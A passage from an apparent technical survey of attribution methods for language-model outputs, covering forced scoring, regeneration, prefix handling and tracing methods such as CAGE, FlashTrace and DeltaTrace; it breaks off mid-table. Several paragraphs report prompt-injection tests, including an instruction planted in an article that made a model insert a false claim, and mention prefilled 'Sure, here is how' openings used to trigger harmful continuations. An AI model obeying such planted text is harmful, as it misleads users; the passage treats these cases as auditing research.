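$$A_i \le -\log B(x_i).$$

A token's score under this method reflects only information that the rest of the prompt doesn't supply. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 90% predictable, its score can't exceed 0.11 nats, even if deleting it would ruin the response. Consistent with this, Shilpika and colleagues observed that tokens with scores near zero were mostly in positions where few replacements were plausible under the model.

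The average is also over probabilities, not log-probabilities, so one favourable replacement can dominate it. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.01 with the real prompt, and a token has two equally likely replacements and almost no chance of being replaced by itself. The response's probability stays at 0.01 with one replacement and falls to 0.000001 with the other. The score is 0.69 nats, whereas averaging the two drops in log-probability would give 4.6. Differences this large are common for whole responses, because small changes in probability at many steps multiply.

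A negative score means that the response would be more likely, on average, with other tokens in that place. In one prompt, the label "Passage" came before a text about the Cassini space probe, and the tokenizer split the label into "Pass" and "age". A small Llama model gave a muddled answer. The token "age" had a negative score for that answer, and the model preferred "entence", as in "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues replaced "age" with "entence", producing the non-word "Passentence", the model gave a more coherent answer. They tested only seven prompts, on eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how often negative scores point to a useful correction.

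### Early words weigh more

When a map sums over the response tokens, the tokens that depend most on the prompt contribute most to it. These tend to come at the beginning of the response. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) measured this in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, using short answers that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave to ambiguous questions. They attributed the centred logit of each generated token to internal features active at the prompt's positions, then summed the absolute scores for each token.

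The total was largest at the first one or two generated tokens and then fell gradually, but at position 31 it was still more than half its peak. One likely reason for the decline is that the first token can depend only on the prompt, while later tokens can also depend on earlier generated words. When Cho and colleagues let generated words receive attribution too, those words received about as much as the prompt by position 25, and more by position 30.

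A decline of this size shifts a whole-response map only modestly towards the earlier tokens. If the totals fell in a straight line from 1 to 0.55 over 31 tokens, the first ten tokens would account for about 39% of the attribution, compared with 32% if every token counted equally. The measurements cover internal features and centred logits, so the shift could be larger or smaller for prompt tokens and log-probabilities.

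The tilt matters because the opening of a response often determines its form before its content. Cho and colleagues sampled 500 answers to the question "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'" and grouped them by both meaning and attribution pattern. The coarsest grouping separated answers by style, such as those with the song title in bold and those that went on to list a band's members. The artist's name, which was often invented, varied widely within each group. This is one example, but it shows how an average over a response can reflect an answer's layout more than the fact in it.

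A single map for a paragraph is also an average of several different maps. Neighbouring tokens in the same answer drew on similar features, but when tokens were more than about 10 to 13 positions apart, the features they drew on were no more alike than those of tokens from two different answers to the same question.

Averaged scores can still identify features that affect the answer. Cho and colleagues picked the ten features with the largest average scores over the full answer and then strengthened or suppressed them inside the model. This moved the answer's logits in the expected direction, and by more on average than doing the same with features picked from the first token, the last token or the first five tokens. The full average is therefore a reasonable summary of what supports an answer in general, but it is less suitable for explaining a particular fact in the middle.

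### Choosing the span

For a question with a short answer, the span to explain should normally be the answer itself. If a model writes "The probe was launched in 1997", that span is "1997". The other words mostly repeat the question, so including them gives credit to the question's wording.

For a claim in a longer text, the span should contain the words that would have to change for the claim to change. Where the span starts matters because everything before it becomes part of the input. In the translation *Le chien est noir*, erasing "dog" from the prompt lowered the log-probability of *chien* by 3.00 nats and didn't affect the later words, while erasing "black" lowered that of *noir* by 2.64. "Dog" therefore ranks first for the span *chien est noir* but scores zero for *est noir*, so a span meant to cover the whole claim that the dog is black has to include the subject. Influence that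 passes through words before the span needs a separate calculation.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute responses sentence by sentence and use the results to check facts. They distinguish sources that caused a statement from sources that support it, and reason that a statement is suspect if the sources that caused it don't support it. Llama-3-8B was substantially better at judging whether its answer was correct when they showed it only the highest-scoring sources for that answer than when they showed it the entire context. Attributing a whole paragraph at once would be less useful here, since it would mix the sources of correct and incorrect statements.

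Explaining a whole response can hide a small but important influence. In one of ContextCite's failures, an article about a Japanese pool player contained a planted instruction telling the model to talk about 10-ball, although he had become world champion in 9-ball, a different game. The model wrote a mostly normal answer but inserted a false reference to 10-ball. ContextCite ranked the instruction among the top three sources but not first, because most of the answer came from the rest of the article. Explaining only the phrase about 10-ball would probably have ranked the instruction first.

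Attributing the whole response works better when all of it results from one decision, as with a refusal. In another test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried to stop the model from summarising an article about Tupper Lake, New York, by hiding an attack in it. The model refused, but the top source was a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused to summarise the article without the attack, so the attribution had found a real cause that the experimenters hadn't planned.

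Explaining a whole response also requires deciding whether to include the end token, which the model produces to stop writing. With the end token included, the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities measures how likely the model is to write exactly this response, rather than any response that begins with it. Suppose erasing "in one sentence" from a prompt lowers the end token's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 but barely changes the probability of the sentence before it. The instruction scores 2.2 nats if the span includes the end token and almost nothing if it doesn't. The end token therefore belongs in the span when the question is about length or why the model stopped. Formatting tokens, such as bullet points and bold markers, belong there only if the question is about layout.

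As a quick check, the analyst can compute how much each response token contributes to a prompt token's score. If most of the score comes from a single token, such as an opening word or a line break, the map explains that token and not the response as a whole. The analyst should then narrow the span or report where the score comes from. As with foils, it is best to choose the span before looking at the maps, because it is easy to try adding different columns until one of the results supports a given explanation, and one is likely to.

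### Letting the model write again

Forced scoring keeps the words fixed. The alternative, and the only option when a service returns nothing but text, is to let the model write again after each erasure and measure how far the meaning has moved. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared five scores for the new text:

- the similarity of embeddings computed for the two whole responses;
- BERTScore, which matches the words of the two texts by their meaning in context;
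- BARTScore, the probability that a separate language model gives to the original response after reading the new one;
- a version of BARTScore that uses a summarisation model;
- the log-odds, according to a model trained to judge logical inference, that the original response implies the new one.

Erasing each part of a long document takes a lot of computation because the model must generate a new response every time. MExGen therefore scores whole sentences first and splits only the most important ones into phrases or words.

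The text-based scores largely agreed with one another but not with log-probability. When DistilBART, a small model, summarized news, the scores' rankings of the input had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with one another but only 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking from log-probability. When Flan-T5-Large answered questions, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.89 with one another and 0.44 to 0.47 with log-probability.

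This gap is unsurprising because the two approaches answer different questions. Forced scoring shows how strongly a part of the prompt supports these exact words. Regeneration shows what the model would have written without that part. Three cases illustrate the difference:

- Erasing a word lowers the probability of *noir* from 0.84 to 0.55. Forced scoring records a loss of 0.42 nats. A model that always picks the most probable token still writes *noir*, so regeneration records no change.
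- Erasing "be brief" turns "Paris" into "The capital of France is Paris". The original wording has become much less likely, but the answer is the same. Forced scoring gives the instruction a high score and a good measure of meaning gives it a low one.
- Erasing a word changes the first word of a response from "Yes" to "No", and the rest of the new response argues the opposite case. Forced scoring keeps "Yes" in place, so the later words may lose little probability. Regeneration picks up the full reversal.

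Even a meaning-based score depends on what counts as the same meaning. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model is asked where Beyoncé was born and answers from a biography that she "was born and raised in Houston". When the words "and raised" are removed from the biography, the model answers that she was born in Houston, and the similarity score falls from 1.0 to 0.4. Both answers are equally correct, so a score built for that question would not change.

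Log-probability was the better general choice in automated tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. They removed the parts of the text that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on several scores. A map usually did best on the score used to produce it, but maps from log-probability did well on the other scores too. They recommend log-probability whenever the probabilities are available. Without the probabilities, they found no clear best choice, though maps from BERTScore came closest to those from log-probability, and maps from embedding similarity were about as close.

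Of 88 machine-learning practitioners who compared maps for news summaries, however, 57% thought the BERTScore map better explained how the model had produced the summary, and 35% chose the log-probability map. They couldn't see what the model would do with an altered article, so they were judging the maps by appearance. The BERTScore map, which is based on meaning, may look more like the reasons a person would give.

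A model's explanation of its own output can also be a better guide to the content of a summary than to its exact wording. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked Granite-3.3-8B to rank the parts of an article by their importance to its own summary, then removed the top-ranked parts. The model's ranking had about 75% to 80% of the effect of MExGen's best ranking when measured by BARTScore on newly written summaries, but only 40% to 50% when measured by the log-probability of the original summary.

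The two approaches sometimes agree. Shilpika and colleagues replaced individual prompt tokens with plausible alternatives and had the models answer again. Replacing tokens that scored higher under forced scoring left fewer responses identical to the original. However, exact matching is a strict test and doesn't measure whether the new responses meant the same thing.

If the model samples its words at random, regenerating a response can change it even when the analyst has erased nothing from the prompt. The analyst can measure this variation by generating several responses to the unchanged prompt. A change after an erasure is evidence that the erased text influenced the response only if it is larger than this variation.

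## Deciding whether earlier generated words can receive attribution

The words a model wrote before the span being explained are also inputs. To explain *noir*, an analyst must decide whether *Le chien est* can receive attribution along with the prompt. The choice matters most with integrated gradients, where it can change how the prompt tokens rank by attribution.

### Eligible, fixed or deleted

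An analyst can let the words the model has already generated receive attribution like any other input. The attribution scores then show which of the preceding tokens helped the model predict the next word. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) takes this approach. It repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the preceding tokens with plausible substitutes and records how far the probability of the explained token falls. It produces one set of scores for all the preceding tokens, without separating the user's tokens from the model's.

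Holding the prefix fixed addresses the narrower question of which prompt tokens account for the next word, given the words the model had already written. Nguyen does this for integrated gradients with a baseline that varies by position. Prompt positions start from zero and generated positions start from their real embeddings, so the embeddings of generated words stay constant along the path and those words get a score of exactly zero. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a similar baseline for diffusion models, masking the prompt and leaving the generated tokens in place.

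The remaining option is to let the prefix receive attribution and then delete its scores. The prompt tokens' scores then come from a calculation in which they shared credit with the generated words, so the map is an incomplete answer to the first question, about all the tokens. It looks like a map made with a fixed prefix because both list only prompt tokens. Analysts seldom want such a map, and usually produce one as a by-product of tidying up the display.

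### When deleting scores changes the ranking

Suppose the prompt asks for a French translation of "The dog is black and the cat is white", and the model has written *Le chien est*. The word "black" is useful for predicting *noir* only because the model has written *chien* and not *chat*. The instruction to write French is useful either way. A toy function captures the difference:

$$f = x_1 g + 0.7\,x_2,$$

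where $x_1$ stands for "black", $x_2$ for the instruction and $g$ for the generated word *chien*. All three inputs are 1 in the real text and 0 in the baseline.

With $g$ eligible, integrated gradients raises all three inputs together from 0 to 1. At the point $\alpha$ of the path, the gradient for $x_1$ is $g = \alpha$, so "black" has little effect early on, when *chien* is barely present. With $g$ held fixed, the gradient for $x_1$ is 1 all the way:

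$$A_{x_1}^{\text{eligible}} = \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 0.5, \qquad A_{x_1}^{\text{fixed}} = \int_0^1 1 \, d\alpha = 1.$$

| Method and treatment of $g$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $g$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, eligible | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients, score deleted | 0.5 | 0.7 | – | 1.2 |
| Integrated gradients, held fixed | 1.0 | 0.7 | – | 1.7 |
| Gradient times input, eligible | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
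| Erasure, eligible | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

The instruction still ranks first after we delete the score of $g$, but "black" ranks first if we hold $g$ fixed instead. Deletion also breaks completeness, because the remaining scores total 1.2, whereas removing both prompt tokens while keeping *chien* would lower $f$ by 1.7.

The gap widens as more generated words are involved. If "black" helped only in combination with $n$ generated words, the first term would be $x_1 g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n$. Integrated gradients would then give "black" a score of $1/(n+1)$ with the prefix eligible and 1 with the prefix fixed. With three generated words, the score with the prefix eligible would fall to 0.25. Shapley values split these products in the same way.

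Gradient times input and single-token erasure give the prompt tokens the same scores whether or not the analyst also scores $g$, because both methods measure one token's effect while every other token keeps its real value. With these methods, the analyst can delete the prefix's scores without changing those of the prompt tokens.

The one exception arises when the analyst scales the scores at each step before adding up several steps. Suppose prompt tokens A and B score 0.6 and 0.4 for the first generated word. For the second word they score 0.1 and 0.2, and the first generated word scores 0.7. The scores at each step already sum to 1, so deleting the generated word's score and adding the steps gives A 0.7 and B 0.6. If the analyst instead deletes that score and then rescales the second step before adding, A gets 0.93 and B gets 1.07. Inseq scales source and prefix scores together by default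 in translation models, so an analyst who wants prompt totals should add the unscaled scores.

Code that removes the prefix's scores may also have held the prefix fixed when computing them. Captum's gradient-based class removes the scores of earlier response tokens, but it also appends the real response tokens to whatever prompt it receives. If the baseline prompt ends in the same response tokens as the real one, those tokens stay the same along the integration path. To check this for integrated gradients, the analyst can print the prefix's scores before the program removes them, since they are all zero if the prefix was fixed.

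### What a fixed prefix keeps and what it cuts off

Holding the prefix fixed keeps the generated words the same, but the model's internal representations of them still change with the prompt. Suppose a prompt says that Marie is a surgeon and asks where she works, and the model has written "She works at the". The embedding of "She" is the same in every text, but the hidden states the model computes at "She", "works" and "the" also draw on the prompt and may carry the information that Marie is a surgeon. Erasing "surgeon" changes those hidden states and makes "hospital" less likely as the next word, so "surgeon" gets credit even if its influence passed through the positions of generated words.

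Freezing the hidden states as well would make every prompt token score zero, because the model computes the next token's logits from the hidden state at the last position, which here belongs to the generated word "the".

The distinction matters for methods that start from an internal layer. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution* uses a path from the activations with the prompt masked to those with the prompt present, then takes each prompt token's score from that token's own position. The generated tokens are the same at both ends of the path, but above the embedding layer their activations generally differ because they already contain information from the prompt. Some of the prompt's effect can therefore be attributed to the generated positions, and a reader who looks only at the prompt scores will miss it.

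A fixed prefix cuts off the prompt's influence on which words the model wrote. Let $F(x, y)$ be the log-probability of *noir* after prompt $x$ and prefix $y$. If a changed prompt $x'$ would have led the model to write a different prefix $y'$, the full difference has two parts:

$$F(x,y) - F(x',y') = \big[F(x,y) - F(x',y)\big] + \big[F(x',y) - F(x',y')\big].$$

Attribution with a fixed prefix divides only the first part among the prompt tokens. Suppose erasing the word "French" from the translation prompt lowers the probability of *noir* from 0.84 to 0.80, because *Le chien est* already shows which language to use. The first part is 0.05 nats. Without the word "French", though, the model might have written "The dog is", after which *noir* has a probability of, say, 0.0001. The second part is 8.99 nats. The instruction therefore scores close to zero, even though *noir* depends almost entirely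 on it.

Letting earlier generated words receive attribution doesn't show how the prompt influenced the output through those words, because the scores stop there. Passing the scores back to the prompt requires a further calculation, which *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds from attribution maps of the individual generation steps.

### How much attribution goes to the model's own words

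Nguyen measured how much attribution the prefix receives when it is eligible, using the model and the 120 short questions from his comparison of scores. He computed integrated gradients for the logit of each generated token, took their absolute values and grouped them by part of the input.

| Part of the input | Share of absolute attribution |
|---|---|
| Words the model had already generated | 29% |
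| The user's question | 25% |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | 10% |
| Chat-template tokens | 36% |

Chat-template tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Much of their 36% goes to the first token of the input, which absorbs a lot of the model's attention but carries no content. Without the template tokens, the model's own words receive the largest share of the remaining attribution, 45%, and the question receives 39%. This map would therefore badly mislead anyone who took it as an account of how the prompt produced the answer.

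The average probably understates the prefix's share for words late in an answer, because the first generated word has no prefix and the second has a prefix of only one word. Cho and colleagues found that the share in another model had reached about 55% by the thirtieth token.

Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and ranked the prompt tokens again. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared 56% of their top five tokens. Both rankings cover only prompt tokens, so comparing them directly shows how deleting the prefix's scores differs from holding the prefix fixed. The disagreement is nearly as large as the one he found between the logit and the probability.

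The limits of his comparison of scores apply here too. He tested one model and one attribution method on answers of at most 16 tokens, and numerical error may account for some of the disagreement. The split could be very different for a page-long essay.

### The invented fact in a summary

In an invented example, a news article says that the engineer Anna Weber studied in Zurich but never mentions her nationality. A model summarising the article writes "Weber, a Swiss engineer". To find where "Swiss" came from, an analyst erases tokens one at a time from the article and from the summary so far. "Swiss" has a probability of 0.60 with nothing erased, and erasing any token not listed has no effect.

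| Erased token | Probability of "Swiss" afterwards | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "a" (summary) | 0.02 | 3.40 |
| "Zurich" (article) | 0.05 | 2.48 |
| "Weber" (summary) | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The summary's own words hold 62% of the attribution, and "a" has the top score. The scores are correct, but they don't explain why the model chose this nationality, since "a" calls for a noun or an adjective and would have helped "German" just as much. The analyst might still conclude that the article had little to do with the mistake and that the model made it up from its own text. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy, which means using attribution to the model's own words to answer a question about the prompt.

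To find out what in the article led to "Swiss", the analyst should hold "Weber, a" fixed and let only the article's tokens receive attribution. "Zurich" then ranks first, probably because the model inferred a nationality from a place of study. Asking why the model wrote "Swiss" rather than "German" would also have lowered the score of "a".

One can check directly whether the article mattered by removing all of it, keeping the prefix and scoring "Swiss" again. If the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.04, the article made "Swiss" 15 times as likely, a contribution of 2.71 nats. By completeness, integrated gradients scores computed with a fixed prefix should add up to the same kind of total, except that the comparison is with a baseline prompt instead of a deleted article. The source can have a large effect even when the prefix receives most of the attribution, because the prefix's share of the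 attribution doesn't measure the size of the source's effect.

The total also helps readers avoid overestimating the article's effect. When only the article's tokens can receive attribution, a colour scale fitted to the highest score will make some of them bright even if the total is 0.03 nats. A total that small means the article had almost no net effect on "Swiss" once the model had written "Weber, a", although large positive and negative scores can cancel. The article may still have influenced the choice of those earlier words.

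The total can also be negative. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) looks for unsupported words by comparing a model that is given the source with one that is given only the preceding words. In its example, the source gives a person's profession but not their nationality, and the generated text calls the person "a french writer". The model with the source predicts "writer" next, so it gives "french" a lower probability than the model without the source does. Because the source made the invented word less likely, it would be a mistake to search the source for a passage that caused it.

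### Why the prefix's share is a poor test

Research on machine translation has tested the related idea that a model invents text when it relies too much on its own prefix and too little on the sentence it is translating. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) measured what share of each prediction came from the source and what share from the prefix, then forced the model to continue from random prefixes. The source's influence dropped sharply at every position, even when the random prefix was a single token. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) caused a model to invent translations by adding a placeholder for an unknown word to the prefix, and found that the source then had little influence on the output.

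In both experiments, the researchers had put the cause of the failure in the prefix, so a low share for the source was the right result. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues studied translations that the model had produced without a forced prefix. They altered 50,000 English sentences by misspelling words, capitalising words or inserting a token at the start, and kept 2,200 cases in which the change turned a reasonable Chinese translation into an unrelated one. The source's share of the attribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.1 higher in the unrelated translations.

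The spread of attribution within the source was more informative. In the unrelated translations, attribution came from fewer source tokens and stayed on nearly the same ones from one generated word to the next. The degree to which it stayed on the same tokens differed between good and unrelated translations by 2.2 to 3.2 standard deviations. A model can therefore draw heavily on its source and still translate it wrongly, and an analyst who looked only at the split between source and prefix would miss the error.

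*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) found that a low contribution from the source predicted invented translations in some cases but not in others. It also found that the contribution of the prefix, the words already generated, rose as the prefix grew. A low share for the source near the end of a long text may therefore reflect only the length of the prefix.

### When the prefix is the right place to look

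Some questions are about how the model's earlier words affected its later ones. If a model repeats a sentence over and over, the earlier copies are likely causes, but an attribution that holds them fixed can't show their influence. The same problem arises when a wrong intermediate result leads to errors in the rest of a calculation. Only a map that lets earlier generated words receive attribution can show which of the model's statements it relied on.

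Cho and colleagues studied this kind of influence in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solving maths problems step by step. They strengthened or suppressed internal features linked to one step and measured whether the logits of a later step moved as predicted. Averaged over two benchmarks, the correlation was 0.64 from the first step to the second and 0.27 from the first to the twelfth. Most pairs that didn't include the first step had correlations within about 0.1 of zero. The most recent step was therefore seldom the most influential, which is a reason to measure the influence of earlier steps instead of assuming that the most recent one matters most.

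The prefix should also be eligible for attribution when the model didn't write it. A developer or an attacker can supply the opening of a response, such as "Sure, here is how", and let the model continue. Because those words are input, an auditor asking what triggered a harmful continuation should treat them as part of the prompt.

By setting a baseline separately for each position, the analyst can make some generated words in the prefix eligible for attribution and hold others fixed. For example, to find which reasoning step led to a wrong answer, the analyst can make the earlier steps eligible and hold the opening words of the answer sentence fixed. This prevents "The answer is" from receiving attribution for making a number likely.

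When earlier generated words can receive attribution and the explained span has several tokens, summing each word's scores over the span tends to give early words higher totals, even if every word has the same effect on each later prediction. A generated word can contribute only to the words after it, so in a 20-word response the first word can receive scores from 19 later predictions and the last word from none. Dividing a word's total by the number of later predictions in the span removes this advantage.

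## Tracing influence through generated words back to the prompt

Attribution scores leave out the prompt's influence through earlier generated words, whether those words receive attribution or stay fixed. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the scores miss the parts of the prompt that affected the answer only through that reasoning. Several recent methods recover these parts by following attribution back through the generated text.

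### An answer that depends on the model's notes

Suppose a prompt has two sentences: $p_1$, "The concert starts at 19:00 and lasts two hours", and $p_2$, a request for the finishing time on a 12-hour clock. The model first generates $y_1$, "The concert ends at 21:00", and then $y_2$, "It ends at 9 pm". The analyst attributes each generated sentence to everything before it and scales that sentence's row of scores to add up to 1. The scores in this example are invented.

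| Explained sentence | $p_1$ (concert times) | $p_2$ (12-hour clock) | $y_1$ ("21:00") |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| $y_2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The largest score in the answer's row belongs to $y_1$, which came almost entirely from the concert times. Direct attribution of the answer therefore understates their influence. It ranks $p_2$ first among the prompt sentences, with 0.3 against 0.1, which suggests that the clock format mattered most and the concert times hardly at all.

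*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem on Qwen3-8B with a task that requires following a value through a chain of variable assignments in a text. As the written reasoning grew longer, the reasoning tokens' share of the answer's attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. Without reasoning, 26% of the relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top tenth of the prompt by attribution, but with reasoning, below 10% did. These figures come from a single example, so they don't show how large the problem usually is.

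### Adding up every route

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, by Walker and Ewetz, presents a method called CAGE that converts a table like the one above into scores for the prompt. It works in four steps:

1. Attribute each generated token to all the tokens before it, using any attribution method, and record the scores in one row per generated token.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
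3. Divide each row by its sum, so that it adds up to 1. Adding a row of zeros for every prompt token makes the table a square matrix $A$.
4. Add up the influence along every path from the prompt to the token being explained.

The influence along a path is the product of the scores on its links. In the example, the concert times influence the answer directly, with a score of 0.1, and through $y_1$, with a score of $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, for a total of 0.64. The clock instruction's total is $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$, so tracing ranks the concert times above the clock instruction, while direct attribution ranks them below it.

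A longer response has many more paths. The matrix $A^2$ contains the sums over all paths with two links, $A^3$ the sums over all paths with three, and so on. The total influence is therefore

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because every link leads to an earlier token. An analyst can also get the same result without inverting a matrix, by working through the response in order. A token's traced score for a part of the prompt is its direct score plus, for each earlier generated token, the link to that token multiplied by that token's own traced score.

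Each generated token's traced scores over the prompt again add up to 1. To explain a longer span, CAGE adds the traced scores of the span's tokens, which gives each token equal weight.

An analyst using CAGE still has to choose an attribution target, because every row of the table has one. With erasure, for example, Walker and Ewetz measure the drop in each generated sentence's log-probability. With another method, they measure the KL divergence between predictions before and after the change. The traced scores combine many explanations of whichever quantity the analyst chose.

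### How much CAGE gained

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They worked with whole sentences to save computation. For each of five attribution methods, they compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up the direct scores for the prompt. There were three datasets:

- Facts, where the model had to list three of the nine facts in the prompt.
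- Math, which consists of word problems with irrelevant sentences added.
- MorehopQA, which asks questions that require combining several pieces of information.

The paper's main gains, an average of 40% and a maximum of 134%, come from a coverage measure on Math alone. The measure counts a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the attribution is between half and one and a half times an equal share. With three relevant sentences, each needs between 17% and 50% of the attribution to count. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, and its three losses were small.

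Most of the average gain came from two of the five methods, erasure and ReAGent, which both replace parts of the input. Their coverage improved by an average of 87%, compared with about 9% for the other three. The measure also gives higher scores to maps that spread attribution evenly, even when one sentence had most of the influence, and tracing tends to spread attribution.

Deletion tests gave smaller but more consistent gains. These tests progressively mask the prompt, starting with the highest-ranked parts, and rescore the original response after each step. The deletion score is the average of these response scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a lower score means the map ranked the important parts higher. Walker and Ewetz used this score, known as RISE, and a variant called MAS, which also penalises attributions whose sizes don't match the drops caused by masking. CAGE did better in all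 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on Math and 11% on the other two datasets, and the largest was 37%.

A traced score may not measure what an analyst wants to know, as an example from the Facts dataset shows. The model repeated the second, third and fifth facts from a list of five, and the analyst wanted to explain the last two lines it wrote. CAGE gave credit to the second fact as well as the third and fifth. Walker and Ewetz explain that the model tracks what it has already listed to avoid repeating it. That may well be a real influence, but the second fact supplied none of the content of the explained lines, so someone checking where that content came from would have to ignore the credit given to it.

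### FlashTrace handles a whole span at once

CAGE needs a separate attribution for every generated token, or at least for every sentence, which takes a lot of computation when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. Pan and colleagues designed FlashTrace to attribute a whole span in one pass and then repeat the process for the reasoning behind it.

FlashTrace scores vectors inside the model instead of changes in log-probability. If $y$ is the vector at some position and $z$ is the part of it that came from an earlier token, the score is

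$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. For $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, removing $z$ shrinks the sum from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. For $z = (-1, 0)$, removing it increases the sum to 5, and FlashTrace sets the negative result to zero.

To explain a span, FlashTrace first adds up the vectors at all of the span's positions. This saves computation because, in each attention head, a source token contributes the same vector to every position that attends to it, multiplied by an attention weight. If two positions in the span attend to a token with weights of 0.2 and 0.5, the token contributes 0.7 times its vector in total. FlashTrace can therefore add the weights first and do the slow vector calculation only once per source token. For a 5,000-token span, Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace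 took under 20 seconds, while Information Flow Routes, the fastest of the earlier methods they compared, took over 38 minutes.

To trace the answer back, FlashTrace attributes it to the whole preceding text and then uses the reasoning tokens' scores as weights for a second pass, which explains those reasoning tokens. Each such repetition is a hop. If $w^{(k)}$ contains the prompt scores from hop $k$, and $\rho_k$ is the share of attribution that went to reasoning tokens, the final prompt scores are

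$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \cdots$$

In the concert example, the first pass gives the two prompt sentences 0.1 and 0.3 and leaves $\rho_0 = 0.6$ on $y_1$. One hop adds $0.6 \times 0.9$ and $0.6 \times 0.1$, so the totals are again 0.64 and 0.36. With several reasoning steps, one hop no longer follows every path. If reasoning tokens received 80% of the attribution in each pass, the prompt would get 20% in the first pass and 16% from one hop, and the other 64% would remain untraced. Pan and colleagues nevertheless use only one hop in their main experiments, because further hops didn't help.

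Their measurements give little evidence that the first hop helped either. On MorehopQA, the RISE deletion score was 0.127 with no hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. The MAS score improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one hop and was back at 0.209 with three. Information Flow Routes had a RISE score of 0.146 in the same test, so FlashTrace did better even without tracing through the reasoning. Pan and colleagues call the effect of the first hop a significant improvement in faithfulness, but the difference is too small to support that.

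FlashTrace's strongest results came from the variable-assignment task, which was scored by the share of relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top 10%. In two versions of the task, FlashTrace found 70% and 76% of them, while Information Flow Routes found 14% and 25%. When Liang and colleagues later repeated the comparison, ranking only tokens from the body of the passage, FlashTrace found 72% and 68% and Information Flow Routes found 81% and 70%. The older method probably improved because question and instruction tokens no longer filled many of its top places. If so, much of the original gap came from including those tokens in the ranking, and restricting the ranking to the passage largely solved the problem without any tracing.

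### DeltaTrace scores the notes and the answer together

CAGE and FlashTrace both explain one piece of text at a time and then join the explanations. DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, avoids this by making the whole response the target. It compares the response's log-probability after the real prompt and after the same prompt with its source tokens masked.

In the concert example, this captures influence that an answer-only target misses. Suppose removing "and lasts two hours" from the prompt lowers the probability of "The concert ends at 21:00" from 0.90 to 0.40, because the prompt no longer gives the length and the model sometimes generates the wrong end time. If the generated sentence "The concert ends at 21:00" is kept, the same removal lowers the probability of "It ends at 9 pm" only from 0.95 to 0.93. The removed words therefore score 0.02 nats if the target is the answer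 alone and 0.83 nats if it is the whole response.

CAGE and DeltaTrace weight the model's notes differently. CAGE counts influence on a note in proportion to how much the answer relied on that note, while DeltaTrace counts the full change in every response token's log-probability. If the model digressed about the concert hall before answering, DeltaTrace would give full credit to the prompt words that caused the digression, even if the answer didn't depend on it. The analyst can avoid this by choosing a narrower span, but the target then leaves out the influence through earlier words.

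DeltaTrace divides the total among the prompt tokens by running the model on both prompts and then making one backward pass. For each operation, this pass uses the slope of the secant, the straight line between the operation's two observed values, instead of the slope at the real input that an ordinary backward pass uses. In the earlier example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, but the secant from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ has a slope of 0.5. Multiplying that slope by the change of 2 in $x$ gives the full change of 1 in $f$.

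Attention multiplies weights by values, and masking the prompt changes both. Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value from 1 to 2, so their product rises by 1.0, from 0.2 to 1.2. DeltaTrace splits this increase by multiplying the change in each quantity by the average of the other. It credits the value with $1 \times 0.4 = 0.4$ and the weight with $0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.6$. Similar rules for other operations ensure that the token scores add up to the measured change in log-probability. Many other splits would also add up correctly. For example, crediting the weight with all of the joint effect of the two changes would give 0.2 to the value and 0.8 to the weight.

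The response tokens receive no attribution, but the backward pass carries credit through their internal representations to the prompt. DeltaTrace also keeps negative scores, so it can show that a prompt token made the response less likely.

### Where DeltaTrace wins and loses

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 stored responses from 13 tasks. DeltaTrace had the best RISE score on 10 tasks and the best MAS score on 11. The table shows RISE scores for some of the tasks where DeltaTrace led most clearly and for the three tasks where it did not have the best score. In the retrieval tasks, the model must find numbers hidden in a long text, either several numbers stored under one key or one number for each of several keys.

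| Task | Information Flow Routes | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MorehopQA | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
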